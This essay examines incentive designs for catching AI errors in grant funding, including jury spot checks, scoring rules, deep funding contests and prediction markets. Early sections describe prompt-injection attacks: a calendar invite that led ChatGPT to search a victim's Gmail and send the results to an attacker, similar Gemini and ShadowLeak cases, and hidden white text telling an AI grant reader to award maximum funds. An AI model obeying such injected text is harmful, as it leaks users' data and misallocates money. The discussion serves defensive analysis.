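# Paying people to find and correct AI errors: incentives for submitters and outside speculators

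## Why one fixed model can be exploited, and who could be paid to catch its errors

Paying outsiders to find errors is one way to use AI models for decisions that some people would profit by distorting. Anyone may submit a model or a model's answers, anyone else may bet that an answer is wrong, and a jury examines a small share of the answers and settles who was right. This system combines practices older than AI models. Companies have long hired auditors and paid hackers who report security holes, and gamblers have long bet on elections in prediction markets, where people trade tokens whose final value depends on a later fact or verdict. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, combined these practices in a September 2025 post responding to a demonstration of how to steal a stranger's email through ChatGPT.

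### The calendar invitation and the grant fund

On 10 September 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT full support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a language model to other programs, so that the chatbot could read a user's Gmail, calendar and notes. Two days later Eito Miyamura, the founder of the AI security firm EdisonWatch, posted an attack that required only the victim's email address. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* describes the steps. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with commands written into its text, which the victim does not have to accept. When the victim later asks ChatGPT for help preparing for the day, the model reads the invitation, carries out the commands, searches the mailbox and sends what it finds to the attacker.

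The attack worked only if the victim had switched on the Google connectors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT's Gmail connector and leak emails*. OpenAI offered the feature in a developer mode in which a person approves the model's actions. Miyamura expected these approvals to offer little protection, because people who see the same confirmation box all day simply click it.

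The trick works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's invitation as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell whose instructions to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it isn't limited to OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes how the security firm Miggo used a similar invitation to get private meeting data out of Google's assistant.

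Buterin replied to Miyamura on 13 September. If an AI allocates funding, he wrote, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can find room for it. (A jailbreak is a text that gets a model to drop the restrictions its makers trained into it. Both posts appear in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025).)

For example, suppose a foundation has $1 million to divide among 200 applicants. Each applicant writes a project description, and a model reads them all and sets each grant. One applicant adds a line in white text on a white page, telling any AI reader to award the largest possible sum. Miyamura's attacker had to wait for the victim to ask about the calendar, but this applicant doesn't, because the foundation has promised that the model will read every description.

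### What the attacker gains from knowing the model

Suppose the foundation announces which model it uses, and anyone can run a copy. An applicant can then test wordings of the hidden line in private. If each wording has a 1 per cent chance of working, an applicant who submits without testing would succeed about once in a hundred tries, and might get caught the other ninety-nine times. An applicant who first tests 500 independent wordings has about a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works, and submits only that one. Because the model doesn't change before the decision, that wording should work again.

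Keeping the model secret would stop applicants from rehearsing against it, but it would also stop them from checking that the fund treated them fairly. Buterin described this dilemma in a January 2024 essay on how cryptocurrency and AI might be combined. He wrote that cryptographers publish their code to make it secure, but that an AI model "being open greatly increases its vulnerability to adversarial machine learning attacks" (quoted in Cryptonewz, 2024).

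The financial incentives to investigate are also weak. If the cheat gains an extra $100,000, the other 199 applicants lose about $500 each on average. None of them individually has reason to spend more than that on investigating, and nobody else involved earns anything by doing so.

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the Ethereum project EigenLayer, replied to Buterin that developers would deal with jailbreaks fairly quickly. They might, but that would stop only the crudest attacks. AMBCrypto's *Why 'info finance' is the future, not 'AI governance,' per Vitalik Buterin* reports Buterin's follow-up remark that jailbreaking shades into milder gaming, "the AI-facing equivalent of wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy" while defrauding people. For example, an applicant could learn by experiment which phrases the model rewards and write the whole application in them. Such an application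 hides nothing and contains no commands, so it is hard to see how a filter would detect it.

Another reply to Buterin proposed constraining the AI with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out fixed rules. A $20,000 cap on any grant would limit how much one cheater could take, but the model would be just as easy to fool about who deserves the money.

### Many models, a spot check and a jury

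Under Buterin's alternative, anyone may contribute a model, and anyone may trigger a spot check, in which a human jury evaluates a small part of the answers. The jurors may use language models to help them. *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (Richardson, 2025) quotes his claim that, compared with building a single model into the system, this approach offers "model diversity in real time" and gives "both model submitters and external speculators" incentives to watch for problems and correct them quickly.

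Using several different models can make errors harder to exploit. Suppose the foundation collects a grant figure from each of five models and uses the middle one. A text that inflates any one model's figure one time in five must now inflate at least three of the five. If the models fail independently, that happens about 6 times in 100. But if entrants each put a thin wrapper around the same commercial model, their models will fail together, and the chance goes back to one in five. Even different models can share a weakness; ChatGPT and Gemini come from rival companies, and both obeyed commands in calendar invitations. *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) complains about this sort of sameness, describing a mainstream vision of enormous data centres that are copies of one another. Open entry allows variety, but somebody still has to build the different models, and the scheme has to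 pay people to make theirs different.

Once the jurors have reviewed the application with the white letters and awarded it nothing, it is clear which models were fooled. If pay depends on agreement with the jury, the owners of those models have a reason to fix them before the next round, and outsiders have a reason to read the applications before the jurors do.

Buterin had argued for this general approach in his January 2024 essay, which sorted the uses of AI in blockchain systems by difficulty. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*, the easiest to get right were those in which the rules stay roughly the same and the individual players become AIs. The hardest were attempts to build one trusted AI for other applications to rely on. In a February 2025 essay, he again argued for keeping the rules simple and letting AIs be the players.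 For the grant fund, any applicant can read and check a rule such as "pay the submitters whose figures come closest to the jury's". The rule also doesn't depend on the text of applications, so nobody can manipulate it by wording an application cleverly.

The February 2025 essay gave a second reason, that answers are often harder to produce than to verify. Dividing $1 million sensibly among 200 projects means reading and comparing 200 descriptions. Confirming that application 17 contains a line of white text takes a minute, once somebody has said where to look. The jury can therefore be small and slow while the models handle most of the work. But the effort saved depends on the kind of mistake. A juror who must decide whether project 17 deserved $12,000 or only $4,000 has to repeat much of the original work.

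### Info finance

In a November 2024 essay, Buterin called the wider approach "info finance". You start with the fact you want to know and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*. Election betting is a familiar example, where people bet to win money and their bets produce a probability that everyone else can read for free.

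Buterin (2024), in *Vitalik: From Prediction Markets to Information Finance*, takes the design that matters for AI errors from the economist Robin Hanson. A community has a trusted but slow and expensive way of making judgments. For each decision, it opens a small market on what the judgment would be and lightly subsidises the trading. In 99.99 per cent of cases nobody makes the judgment, and the market either refunds its traders or uses its own price as the answer. In the other 0.01 per cent, chosen at random or by trading volume, the community makes the judgment and pays the traders accordingly. Traders cannot be sure which cases will be judged, so they have to treat every case as one that might be.

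Judging only one decision in 10,000 saves a lot of money. If a careful verdict costs $2,000, judging all 10,000 decisions costs $20 million, while judging one costs 20 cents per decision, plus the subsidies. But the expected reward shrinks in the same proportion. If unjudged markets refund everybody, a speculator who would win $100 on a verdict can expect one cent before the draw. A fund with 200 applications per round would also get only one verdict every fifty rounds on average. Buterin's fraction suits a platform with millions of small decisions, but a grant fund would have to check far more often.

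No skilled human will study a question for a few hundred dollars of profit, but Buterin expected AI traders to extract decent information from markets with as little as $10 of volume. Evidence from the last two years supports him on AI's forecasting ability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, with general models about six months behind. It adds that a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The paper also lists conditional forecasts (what would follow *if* a given thing happened) among the abilities still to be established. Info finance relies on these whenever a market has to compare two decisions. What a jury will think of application 17 is a simpler question, but it is still quite different from the elections and economic figures on which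 forecasters are usually tested.

Buterin included public funding in his list of uses from the start. He complained that the existing ways of funding shared projects on Ethereum had become popularity contests, in which contributors had to campaign on social media and those who did quiet background work received too little. So the grant fund could still be gamed if it replaced the model with a vote. In February 2026 he combined AI and markets again, in a plan for organisations whose members govern by voting on a blockchain (Rodrigues, 2026). Personal AI models would cast the routine votes and pass only critical matters to their owners, and prediction markets would reward good proposals and filter out spam.

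### The people and the money

A submitter enters a model, or just a list of 200 figures, in the grant fund. A speculator is an outsider who bets that an accepted figure is wrong. A challenger formally disputes a particular figure, which forces a check of it. One person can be both speculator and challenger, for example by betting against the figure for application 17 and then calling for the check that settles the bet. Jurors decide, after careful consideration, what the figure should have been.

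There are four ways to pay somebody for finding the white text. A submitter can earn money for accuracy by entering a model that ignores the text and so comes closer to the jury's figure. A speculator can earn money by trading. Suppose a token worth $1 if the jury upholds the grant sells for 80 cents, and the opposite token sells for 20 cents. Someone who has spotted the white text can buy the opposite token and collect $1 if the jury strikes the grant out. A challenger can earn a reward for a successful dispute, either from the fund or from whoever defended the bad answer. Finally, the fund can pay a bounty for each valid fault that anyone reports, which requires no bet or opponent.

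The bounty is the most familiar of these to software companies, and it leaves every decision to the owner. Researchers at the security firm Radware found another way to extract email data from ChatGPT and reported it to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform for such reports. OpenAI took about six weeks to fix it, told the researchers little in the meantime, and marked the report closed on 3 September, according to heise online's *ShadowLeak*. A speculator with an open market and an independent jury would not have had to wait for OpenAI's judgment.

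Letting anyone challenge a decision also allows nuisance challenges. If challenges are free, a disgruntled applicant can dispute all 199 rival grants and overwhelm the jury. Designers therefore ask participants for a deposit (other writers call it a stake or bond), which they pay in advance and lose if the jury rules against them. Taking part or all of the deposit as a penalty is called slashing.

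Deposits also discourage Sybils, the false identities that one participant can run when entry is anonymous. Suppose the fund offers a prize to any submitter who matches the jury on five yes-or-no questions. Pure guessing succeeds one time in 32. Someone who enters separate random guesses under 100 names has a 96 per cent chance of at least one perfect entry, which will look like the work of an expert. With a deposit of $200 per entry, the guesser has to put up $20,000, and loses most of it if the fund slashes the entries that do badly.

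### Three kinds of error

So far "wrong" has covered several different things, and the difference decides which of these payments can work.

The fund might fail to run the computation as promised, either by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it named or by changing the figures afterwards. A challenger can catch this without judging the merits of any project, by rerunning the computation with the same model, text and settings, including any random choices, and comparing the results. This check can't catch the white letters, because the model did run as promised on exactly the text the applicant supplied, and a second run will produce the same inflated grant.

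A wrong answer to a factual question, by contrast, can be checked against evidence. Suppose an applicant writes that 40,000 people use the software and the model accepts this, but the download records show 400. Getting the records may take time and money, but they exist regardless of what anyone thinks of the project, and two honest juries that saw them would agree.

A model can also judge poorly on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a library of translation tools deserved $12,000 or only $4,000. Kannan raised this problem with Buterin in the same exchange in which he dismissed jailbreaks. Markets seemed to him a weak way to make funding decisions, because what is best to fund has no correct answer, even in the future, so the bet can never be settled. In a follow-up that AMBCrypto quotes, Buterin said that "You always have to bootstrap from some ground truth signal that you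 trust", and that realistically the signal should be a human jury.

That is enough to settle the bets, but it doesn't answer Kannan's objection, because a "wrong" grant now means one that the jurors would not have made. Speculators will make money by predicting the jurors' decisions, including their mistakes. If an application's polish sways the jurors as much as it swayed the model, speculators can't profit by pointing that out.

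## Paying submitters by how well they match a sample of human judgments

The grant fund could pay the submitters whose figures come closest to the jury's, but if the jury worked out all 200 grants, the submitters' figures would be unnecessary. Distilled human judgement avoids this by having the models answer every question and the jury answer only a few. The models that best match the jury on those few questions then determine the answers to the rest.

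### From 200 shares to a penalty

The fund first publishes its list of 200 projects. Each submitter assigns every project a share of the money, with the shares adding up to 1. Jurors then look at a small number of pairs and say which project in each pair deserves more, and how many times more. Comparisons are easier to judge than absolute figures. A juror who has no idea whether project 17 should get 0.3 or 0.6 per cent of the pool may be quite sure that it should get less than project 58. Submitters don't know which pairs the jurors will see, so they have to take care over every share.

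A scoring rule then turns each list into a penalty. If the jury says that project B deserves r times as much as project A, and a list gives them shares of x_A and x_B, the rule is

penalty = Σ (ln x_B − ln x_A − ln r)²

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the jury's comparisons. The lowest penalty is the best.

Suppose the jury says that B deserves 4 times as much as A. A list with A at 0.2 and B at 0.8 has that ratio, so its penalty is 0. Now suppose hidden text in A's application misleads a submitter's model into putting A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. The ratio is now 1/4 instead of 4, which is off by a factor of 16, so the penalty is (ln 16)², or about 7.69. A submitter who makes no effort and gives both projects the same share gets a penalty of about 1.92.

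Because the rule uses logarithms, giving a project four times too much carries the same penalty as giving it four times too little. Squaring also encourages honesty, at least if submitters pay the penalty in money. A submitter who thinks the jury is equally likely to say "4 times" or "the same" does best by giving their honest middle estimate, 2. The penalty for answering 2 is 0.48 either way, while the penalty for answering 4 is either zero or 1.92, which averages 0.96.

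### What happens when the jury checks 1 per cent of pairs

If the jury checks only one pair in a hundred, the expected penalty for getting A and B the wrong way round falls from 7.69 to about 0.08. The fund could multiply every penalty by 100 to make up for this, but then an unlucky submitter would face a penalty of 769 for one bad pair, which somebody with only a prize to lose can't pay.

The sample is more likely to catch an error than this suggests, because each project belongs to many pairs. Two hundred projects make 19,900 pairs, and project 17 is in 199 of them. A random 1 per cent sample contains 199 pairs, and about two of them should involve project 17. If a model overrates that project 16-fold relative to all the others, the model's expected penalty is about 15, and the chance that the jury sees the project at least once is about 87 per cent. An audit of 1 per cent of the projects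 would miss project 17 in 99 rounds out of 100.

This protection is much weaker against modest cheating. A submitter who takes a bribe to raise project 17's share by half adds only about 0.33 to the expected penalty. The larger the penalties for honest lists, the harder this increase is to notice, and the contests below suggest that those penalties are very large.

### Paying for a share of the best combination

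Buterin's design uses the weighted combination of lists that best fits the jury's judgments, rather than the single best list. It pays each submitter in proportion to the weight, or coefficient, on their list. In his toy case, two lists received coefficients of 0.199 and 0.801. With a prize pool of $30,000, their owners would receive $5,970 and $24,030.

This gives submitters a reason to submit lists that differ from each other. Suppose the jury says "4 times", one list gives 8 and another gives 2. Each list alone has a penalty of 0.48. If the fund averages the logarithms of 8 and 2 with equal coefficients, the errors cancel, so the result is 4 and the penalty is zero. Each submitter gets half the money. A third submitter whose list also gives 8 would add nothing to the fit.

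For the same reason, an exact duplicate should earn its owner nothing extra. If the owner of the first list enters it under ten names, the ten coefficients must still add up to 0.5, and the owner still gets half the pool. With first, second and third prizes, three copies of the best list might take all three.

The argument works less well when someone copies another person's list. The fit determines only the total coefficient for identical lists, and any split of that total fits equally well, so a thief who enters a copy could take part of the original submitter's pay. Also, with hundreds of slightly altered copies and only a few hundred comparisons, at least one copy will by luck match the jurors' inconsistencies better than the original does and earn a coefficient for it.

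### What the contests found

The main trials of the scheme have been in deep funding, which divides money among open-source Ethereum projects and the software they depend on. The original plan covered 34 core projects and their dependencies, about 4,300 code repositories in total. Buterin committed more than $170,000 for the projects. The organisers offered submitters $30,000 for models and another $20,000 for improvements to the contest's design, according to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the forum thread where entrants described their work.

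The organisers later narrowed the task to 45 repositories. Expert jurors made about 700 comparisons among them, and submitters sent in 30 entries. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that the organisers then divided the funds using the winning model's predictions. Because they used only that one list, the trial didn't test whether combining different lists would have done better.

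How much the models added is also debatable. With 700 comparisons, each of the 45 projects came up about 31 times on average. In *Deep Funding*, David Gasquez, a successful entrant in these contests, asks why the organisers don't use such comparisons to reward projects directly. He adds that nobody has a process for judging whether the final weights are any good. The contest measures only how well a model matches the jury.

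The case for models is stronger when there are thousands of questions. The next round, part of the 24th series of grants run by the Ethereum funding organisation Gitcoin (GG24), had $350,000 to divide among 98 repositories and their dependencies. Entrants gave each repository a share of the money (Level I), estimated how much of its value was its own work (Level II), and divided the remainder among its dependencies (Level III). In the organisers' example, go-ethereum, a program for running the Ethereum network, gets a share of 0.1, or $35,000. If 80 per cent of its value is its own work, it keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to its dependencies. Level III alone required 3,677 shares, far more than any jury would want to set by hand.

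Simple formulas don't seem able to replace the jurors. One Level I entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* ranked the 98 repositories with PageRank, which rates a project highly if important projects depend on it. The ranking's correlation with the jury's weights was slightly negative (−0.13). Jurors gave high marks to specifications and to finished programs such as go-ethereum, which other software rarely depends on.

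But the jurors were also hard to predict. In the 45-repository contest, duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, ignored all outside information and searched for the 45 shares that best fitted 374 public comparisons under the contest's own formula. The average squared error was still 4.22, which corresponds to missing the jurors' stated ratios by a factor of about eight, even on the comparisons used for the fit. Jurors disagreed with each other, so no single list could satisfy them all. With errors of this size, an honest list would receive a total penalty of about 840 over 199 comparisons, and the bribed submitter's extra 0.33 would be too small to notice.

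Gitcoin's earlier GG23 challenge produced much better results, but it set an easier task. Entrants had to predict how a grant round would divide $1.5 million among its projects. They had 36 hours between the publication of the project list and the start of donations. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports 11 valid models and prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. Gasquez won with an error of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for a model that uses no information about the projects. The worst entry had an error of 0.034.

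These are root mean square errors in projects' shares of the funding pool. In *Predictive Funding Competition for GG23*, the proposal for the challenge, a project receiving $10,000 from a $100,000 round has a share of 0.10. An error of 0.016 is therefore 1.6 percentage points of the pool. In a fund with 200 projects, the average share is half a percentage point, so an error of that size would be about three times the average grant.

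More importantly, the models had to predict the actual result of the round, and no jury had judged what the projects deserved. The useful predictors included the number of past contributors, the amount each had given and how much attention a project attracted. Buterin had complained that such funding turned into a popularity contest, and the winning models showed that popularity can be predicted. The organisers suggest a good use for the models, which is to check for false identities when a project raises far more than the models predicted.

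### Prizes and deposits

A fixed prize changes what a sensible submitter should enter. Take the submitter who thought "4 times" and "the same" were equally likely. The honest answer of 2 can't win if one rival answers 4 and another answers 1, because one of them will be exactly right. The submitter would do better to enter both 4 and 1 under different names and collect the prize whichever answer the jury gives.

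Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta write in *Deep Funding* that they moved away from prizes alone partly because builders had an incentive to submit several models and get paid for whichever happened to be accurate. Under their newer design, submitters stake money on their predictions by trading in a market, and can lose it.

Deposits remove the advantage of submitting many variants if gains and losses are proportional to the money at risk. Someone who puts $500 on "4 times" and $500 on "the same" will win on one and lose on the other. A hundred identical entries with $10 each earn the same as one entry with $1,000. The submitter gets the average result of all the variants, whereas a prize would pay for the best one.

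The hedge fund Numerai has run a contest on this principle for years. It gives outsiders disguised financial data, and they predict which stocks will do well. They can stake the fund's cryptocurrency, NMR, on their predictions. Numerai increases the stakes behind good predictions and destroys part of the stakes behind bad ones. It combines the entries into a "meta model" that gives more weight to predictions with larger stakes. It also scores each prediction on what it adds to the meta model, so a competent prediction that copies everyone else's earns little. Buterin's coefficients serve much the same purpose.

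Unlike the grant fund, Numerai needs no jury or sample, because the stock market eventually reveals the return on every stock in the list. Deposits favour people with money, so a student with an excellent model and $50 has little influence next to a mediocre trader with $50,000. Yeung and colleagues kept the prize contest open for model builders who had nothing to stake.

### Reading the answers off the leaderboard

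Contests usually show entrants a public leaderboard while they work. The scores help honest submitters improve their models, but every score also leaks information about the jury's hidden answers.

Suppose the score is the average absolute error over 98 hidden originality figures. An entrant submits a list of zeros, then changes the first figure to 1 and submits again. If the hidden answer for that project is 0.8, its error drops from 0.8 to 0.2, and the overall score improves by 0.6/98, or about 0.006. The entrant can work backwards from that improvement to the hidden answer. By repeating this for each project, the entrant can learn all 98 figures in 99 submissions without looking at a single project.

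A team called Omniacs.DAO did something close to this. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, they describe submitting lists of all zeros, all ones, all halves and random numbers at Level II until they had worked out the scoring formula. A list that gave every project 0.76 briefly had the top score. They then fitted statistical models to their own past scores to find better lists.

At Level I the team, working with ChatGPT and Grok, found that a file with missing entries scored surprisingly well, so they gave nothing to every project after roughly the first 69. This cut their error from 0.3626 to 0.3275, and further tuning brought it to 0.3263, which put them in first place before the final hidden data came in. Omniacs.DAO concluded that the jury disliked spreading money thinly, but it is equally possible that jurors had hardly compared those projects yet. Under the log-ratio rule, giving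 a project nothing would have ruined the score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. By then the organisers were instead converting the jury's comparisons into shares and adding up the absolute differences, so leaving out a small project added almost nothing to the error.

The choice of formula matters this much in ordinary cases too. An entrant called Ash assigned 7 per cent of one Ethereum program's dependency money to go-bip39, a small tool the program uses only during setup. The jury assigned it 0.02 per cent. The penalty for this mistake is about 0.07 if measured as an absolute difference, but it would be about 34 in a log-ratio comparison with a correctly weighted dependency.

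In Level III, a submitter could get a near-perfect leaderboard score without predicting any of the jury's weights. About a week before the contest ended, the organisers released the jury's weights for three of the 83 repositories. Ash found that the public score was the total error on those three, divided by three, so changing the weights for the other 80 had no effect on it. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, copied the released weights into an entry and reached an error of about 0.00000000016, which came only from rounding.

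Another entrant in the same thread as Anas compared a model's errors on partly seen repositories with its errors on new ones. The model had 162 known weights from the three repositories to learn from. Its average error was 0.0029 when it predicted some of a repository's weights after seeing the others, and 0.0151, about five times as large, when it predicted a whole repository it had never seen. The larger figure is more relevant to a fund that uses models to save work on unexamined projects.

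### Hidden tests, published methods and reusable models

The obvious remedy is to rank entrants on jury answers that never appear on the leaderboard. In the 2025 contest, this exposed at least one overfitted model, which had learned the quirks of the known data. In the thread where duemelin posted, another entrant, kwachunling, describes a neural network that reached the provisional top ten but earned no points in the final ranking.

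*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes how Omniacs.DAO took sixth place in the final ranking, despite the hidden comparisons, by deliberately overfitting to the public leaderboard. The public and hidden comparisons came from the same jurors and covered the same 45 projects, so a list fitted to the jurors' preferences in one set would do fairly well on the other. That may be acceptable for those 45 projects, since the aim is to match the jurors, but it doesn't help with evaluating any other project.

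A stricter method is to create the test after entries close. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, describes this approach in a contest among AI coding systems, which offered $1 million to the first open-source entry to pass 90 per cent. The organisers began collecting the test questions only after 616 teams had entered. The grant fund could likewise lock all the lists and then draw the jury's pairs. Nobody could probe answers that didn't exist yet, but honest entrants would also lose their feedback and everyone would wait longer for a result.

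Copying needs a different remedy. In *Fork Intelligence*, qsimeon describes a programming contest in which rivals' code was public. He used an AI agent to collect the best ideas from that code and scored higher on the local test than any of the entries he drew on. The deep funding organisers let entrants publish their methods after submissions closed, so rivals couldn't use them in the same round. In GG24 they set aside $10,000 for good write-ups and gave no prize to entrants who didn't write one.

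When methods are published, judges who read them carefully can see how a score came about. One GG24 entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* presents a "production-grade, mathematically rigorous pipeline" with pages of equations, but its comparisons come from a placeholder that turns repository names into arbitrary numbers. The author says so and invites others to plug in a real model. The 2025 judges gave Omniacs.DAO one of five $2,000 write-up awards, even though one judge mentioned that the team had created dummy accounts. The team had explained how to exploit the contest, so the award was close to a bounty for reporting a fault in the scoring system.

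The organisers would also like submitters to hand over working models, which they call bots, instead of spreadsheets of answers. They couldn't reuse the GG23 entries in GG24 because they had only the answers. They can test a working model on new projects in every round, which makes memorised answers useless. The organisers have already tried a version of this, using the winner of the 45-repository trial to pick 80 of 201 new candidates for GG24. They then removed 27 by hand because those projects were inactive or self-described apps.

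However, reusable models bring back the problem Buterin started with. The GG23 retrospective suggests a platform where anyone could query the models for a fee. An applicant could then pay to test 500 versions of a project description before submitting the best one. The fund would need to keep some models private until applications closed, or at least change them often.

### Do many submitters mean many different models?

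Each of the grant fund's five models fails one time in five. If half of each model's failures come from a weakness they all share, the chance that a text fools at least three of them rises from about 6 per cent to about 11 per cent, even though each model still fails just as often.

Measurements suggest that shared weaknesses are common. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models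 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. A contest that selects the most accurate entrants may therefore select entrants that tend to make the same mistakes.

These tests used questions with known answers, and none of them measured whether the same hidden text fools several models. Ash's work on Level III is closer to the grant fund's task, though it is a single case. He collected more than 500 ratings from language models through the AI search company Perplexity, using six kinds of prompt. Every batch included a low rating for immer, a library that the programming tool Hardhat uses to track its internal state. The jury thought immer deserved 11 per cent of Hardhat's dependency money, while Ash's model gave it 4. Changing the wording of the question hadn't produced an independent opinion. For another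 underrated dependency, it helped to count how many of Hardhat's files used it, which gave Ash evidence from outside the language models.

The organisers made the entries more alike by giving everyone the same starting list. In the Level III model that learned from 162 known weights, a dependency's rank on that list accounted for 60 per cent of the total measured importance of the 45 inputs. Anas also relied mainly on the starting weights, and Omniacs.DAO began from a public baseline. Starting from a decent list is sensible when the prize goes to the lowest error. Payment by coefficients would give submitters more reason to depart from the list, but an organiser who wants independent errors might do better to publish no starting list, even if some entries are worse as a result.

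## Letting outsiders bet against an answer

A submitter in a model contest has to weigh every project on the list. Someone who knows that project 17 copied most of its code from another library, but knows nothing about the other 199 projects, can't sensibly enter. In a prediction market, that person can bet on project 17 alone. Yeung and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for moving deep funding from contests to markets. A market also helps when all the models share a mistake, because one well-informed outsider can correct it.

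### How a price becomes a grant

In their design, each project has a token. After trading ends, the jury decides what share of the money each project deserves, and each token pays out that share of a dollar. If the jury gives go-ethereum 10 per cent, its token pays 10 cents. Anyone can swap $1 for a complete set of tokens, one for each project, or swap a complete set back for $1. The jury's shares add up to 1, so a complete set always pays $1. Swapping also keeps the sum of the token prices close to $1. If they added up to $1.10, a trader could buy sets for $1, sell the tokens separately and keep 10 cents per set.

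The fund then uses the prices as its answer. In the spring of 2026 the leading tokens in the GG24 round were foundry, a toolkit for writing and testing Ethereum programs, at 3.3 per cent, and go-ethereum at 3.1 per cent. At those prices the two projects would have received $11,550 and $10,850 of the $350,000. A trader who expected the jury to give go-ethereum 5 per cent could buy its token for 3.1 cents and expect to collect 5 cents later. Buying raises the price, and the grant with it, until nobody expects to profit by buying more, so the trader can change the answer without filing a complaint or persuading anyone.

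A market price can be a better guide than a jury's verdict. Suppose half the available jurors would score a library at 0.6 and the other half at 0.9. A single juror will give one of those two numbers, but a trader who doesn't know which juror will be chosen should pay 0.75, the average across all the available jurors, most of whom never look at the library. This averaging matters a lot when juries are small.

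### Bets that count only if the jury looks

Deep funding also requires a measure of how much of each project's value comes from its own work, which the organisers call its originality. Each project has an UP token, which pays the jury's originality score, and a DOWN token, which pays 1 minus that score. The jury can't score every project, so a project's tokens pay only if the jury evaluates it.

Yeung and colleagues do this with an extra layer of tokens. Suppose the jury will evaluate ten of 98 projects. A trader pays $1 for 98 claims, one on each project. The claims on the ten evaluated projects pay 10 cents each and the rest pay nothing, so the full set is still worth $1. The trader can split a claim on any project into one UP and one DOWN token, or use it to buy either token.

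For example, a trader puts in $1,000 and gets 1,000 claims on each project. DOWN tokens on project 17 cost 0.05 of a claim, so the trader's 1,000 claims on that project buy 20,000 of them, if we ignore the effect of the purchase on the price. Three things can happen:

- The jury doesn't evaluate project 17. The trader's other claims pay the full $1,000.
- The jury evaluates it and gives it 0.80. The DOWN tokens pay $400 and the claims on the other nine evaluated projects pay $900, for a profit of $300.
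- The jury evaluates it and gives it 1.00. The DOWN tokens are worthless and the trader gets back $900.

The same $1,000 can also back bets on the other 97 projects, because each project has its own claims.

Traders buy UP and DOWN with claims, not dollars, so the chance of an evaluation doesn't affect the price. A price of 0.80 means that traders expect a score of 0.80 if the jury evaluates the project, however many projects it evaluates. But a low chance of evaluation reduces the expected reward. The trader's possible $300 profit is worth only about $31 in advance, since the jury will evaluate roughly one project in ten.

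Yeung and colleagues compare traders, who don't know which projects the jury will choose, to students who must study every topic because any of them may come up in the exam.

This works as intended only if the jury chooses projects at random. The same proposal also has jurors evaluate projects whose prices are volatile, and those that somebody pays to have evaluated. Suppose traders think there is a 10 per cent chance of a scandal showing that a project copied most of its code. Its originality would be 0.3 if that happened and 0.8 if it didn't. With random checks, the UP token should cost the average, 0.75. But if the jury always investigates scandals and checks only one quiet project in 100, most evaluations will follow a scandal, and the token will be worth only about 0.34. The fund would then underpay a project that is probably fine. One solution is to pay traders only on randomly chosen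 evaluations, and use the others just to correct the grants.

### Traders bet on the jury's mistakes too

A trader gets paid for predicting the jury's score, even if the score is wrong. Suppose a project's true originality is 0.70, but everyone knows jurors tend to overrate projects like it by 0.10. A trader who sells UP tokens at 0.75 because the true figure is 0.70 will lose money when the jury scores it 0.80. So the price should settle at the true value plus any bias traders can foresee.

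Yeung and colleagues suggest choosing the jurors late or hiding their identities while trading is open. Traders who don't know the jurors' leanings would have no better basis for a bet than the project's merits. This deals with individual jurors' quirks, such as a fondness for one programming language, but not with mistakes that most jurors make, because traders can predict those without knowing who the jurors are.

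GG24 gave traders some good clues of this kind. *Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) describes the app Niemerg built to collect the jury's judgments. The app shows jurors an AI model's recommended choice and ratio for each pair of projects, and gives software maintainers a table of dependencies filled in with AI-suggested weights. By his account, maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven entries. Niemerg published the app's code, and at least one contestant in the model contest used the suggested weights as his main guide to the jury. A trader could do the same, and the market would then pay people to predict an AI model's suggestions.

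### A project that bets on itself

A higher originality score lets a project keep more of its grant, so it has an obvious reason to buy its own UP token.

Suppose it pushes the price towards 1.00, and the jury then scores it at 0.80. An UP token bought at 0.95 pays 0.80, a loss of 15 cents. A speculator who bought DOWN at 0.05 gets 0.20, four times the price. On 100 tokens, the project loses $15 and the speculator makes $15. (For simplicity, assume the jury evaluates this project and each claim is worth $1.)

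The organisers argue in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that such attempts make the system more resilient, because they increase the profits available to honest traders. They contrast this with grant rounds decided by donations, where a project caught using false identities risks only its reputation. But the project also collects a grant, and the $15 loss may be small compared with the increase in that grant, depending on how much money it takes to move the price.

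### Who pays for the information

Betting only moves money between traders, so if an informed trader makes $100, someone else has to lose $100. Plenty of fans will risk losing money for fun on a big football match, but few people will do so on the originality of a code library. A trader who sees a stranger eager to buy may also suspect that the stranger knows something they don't.

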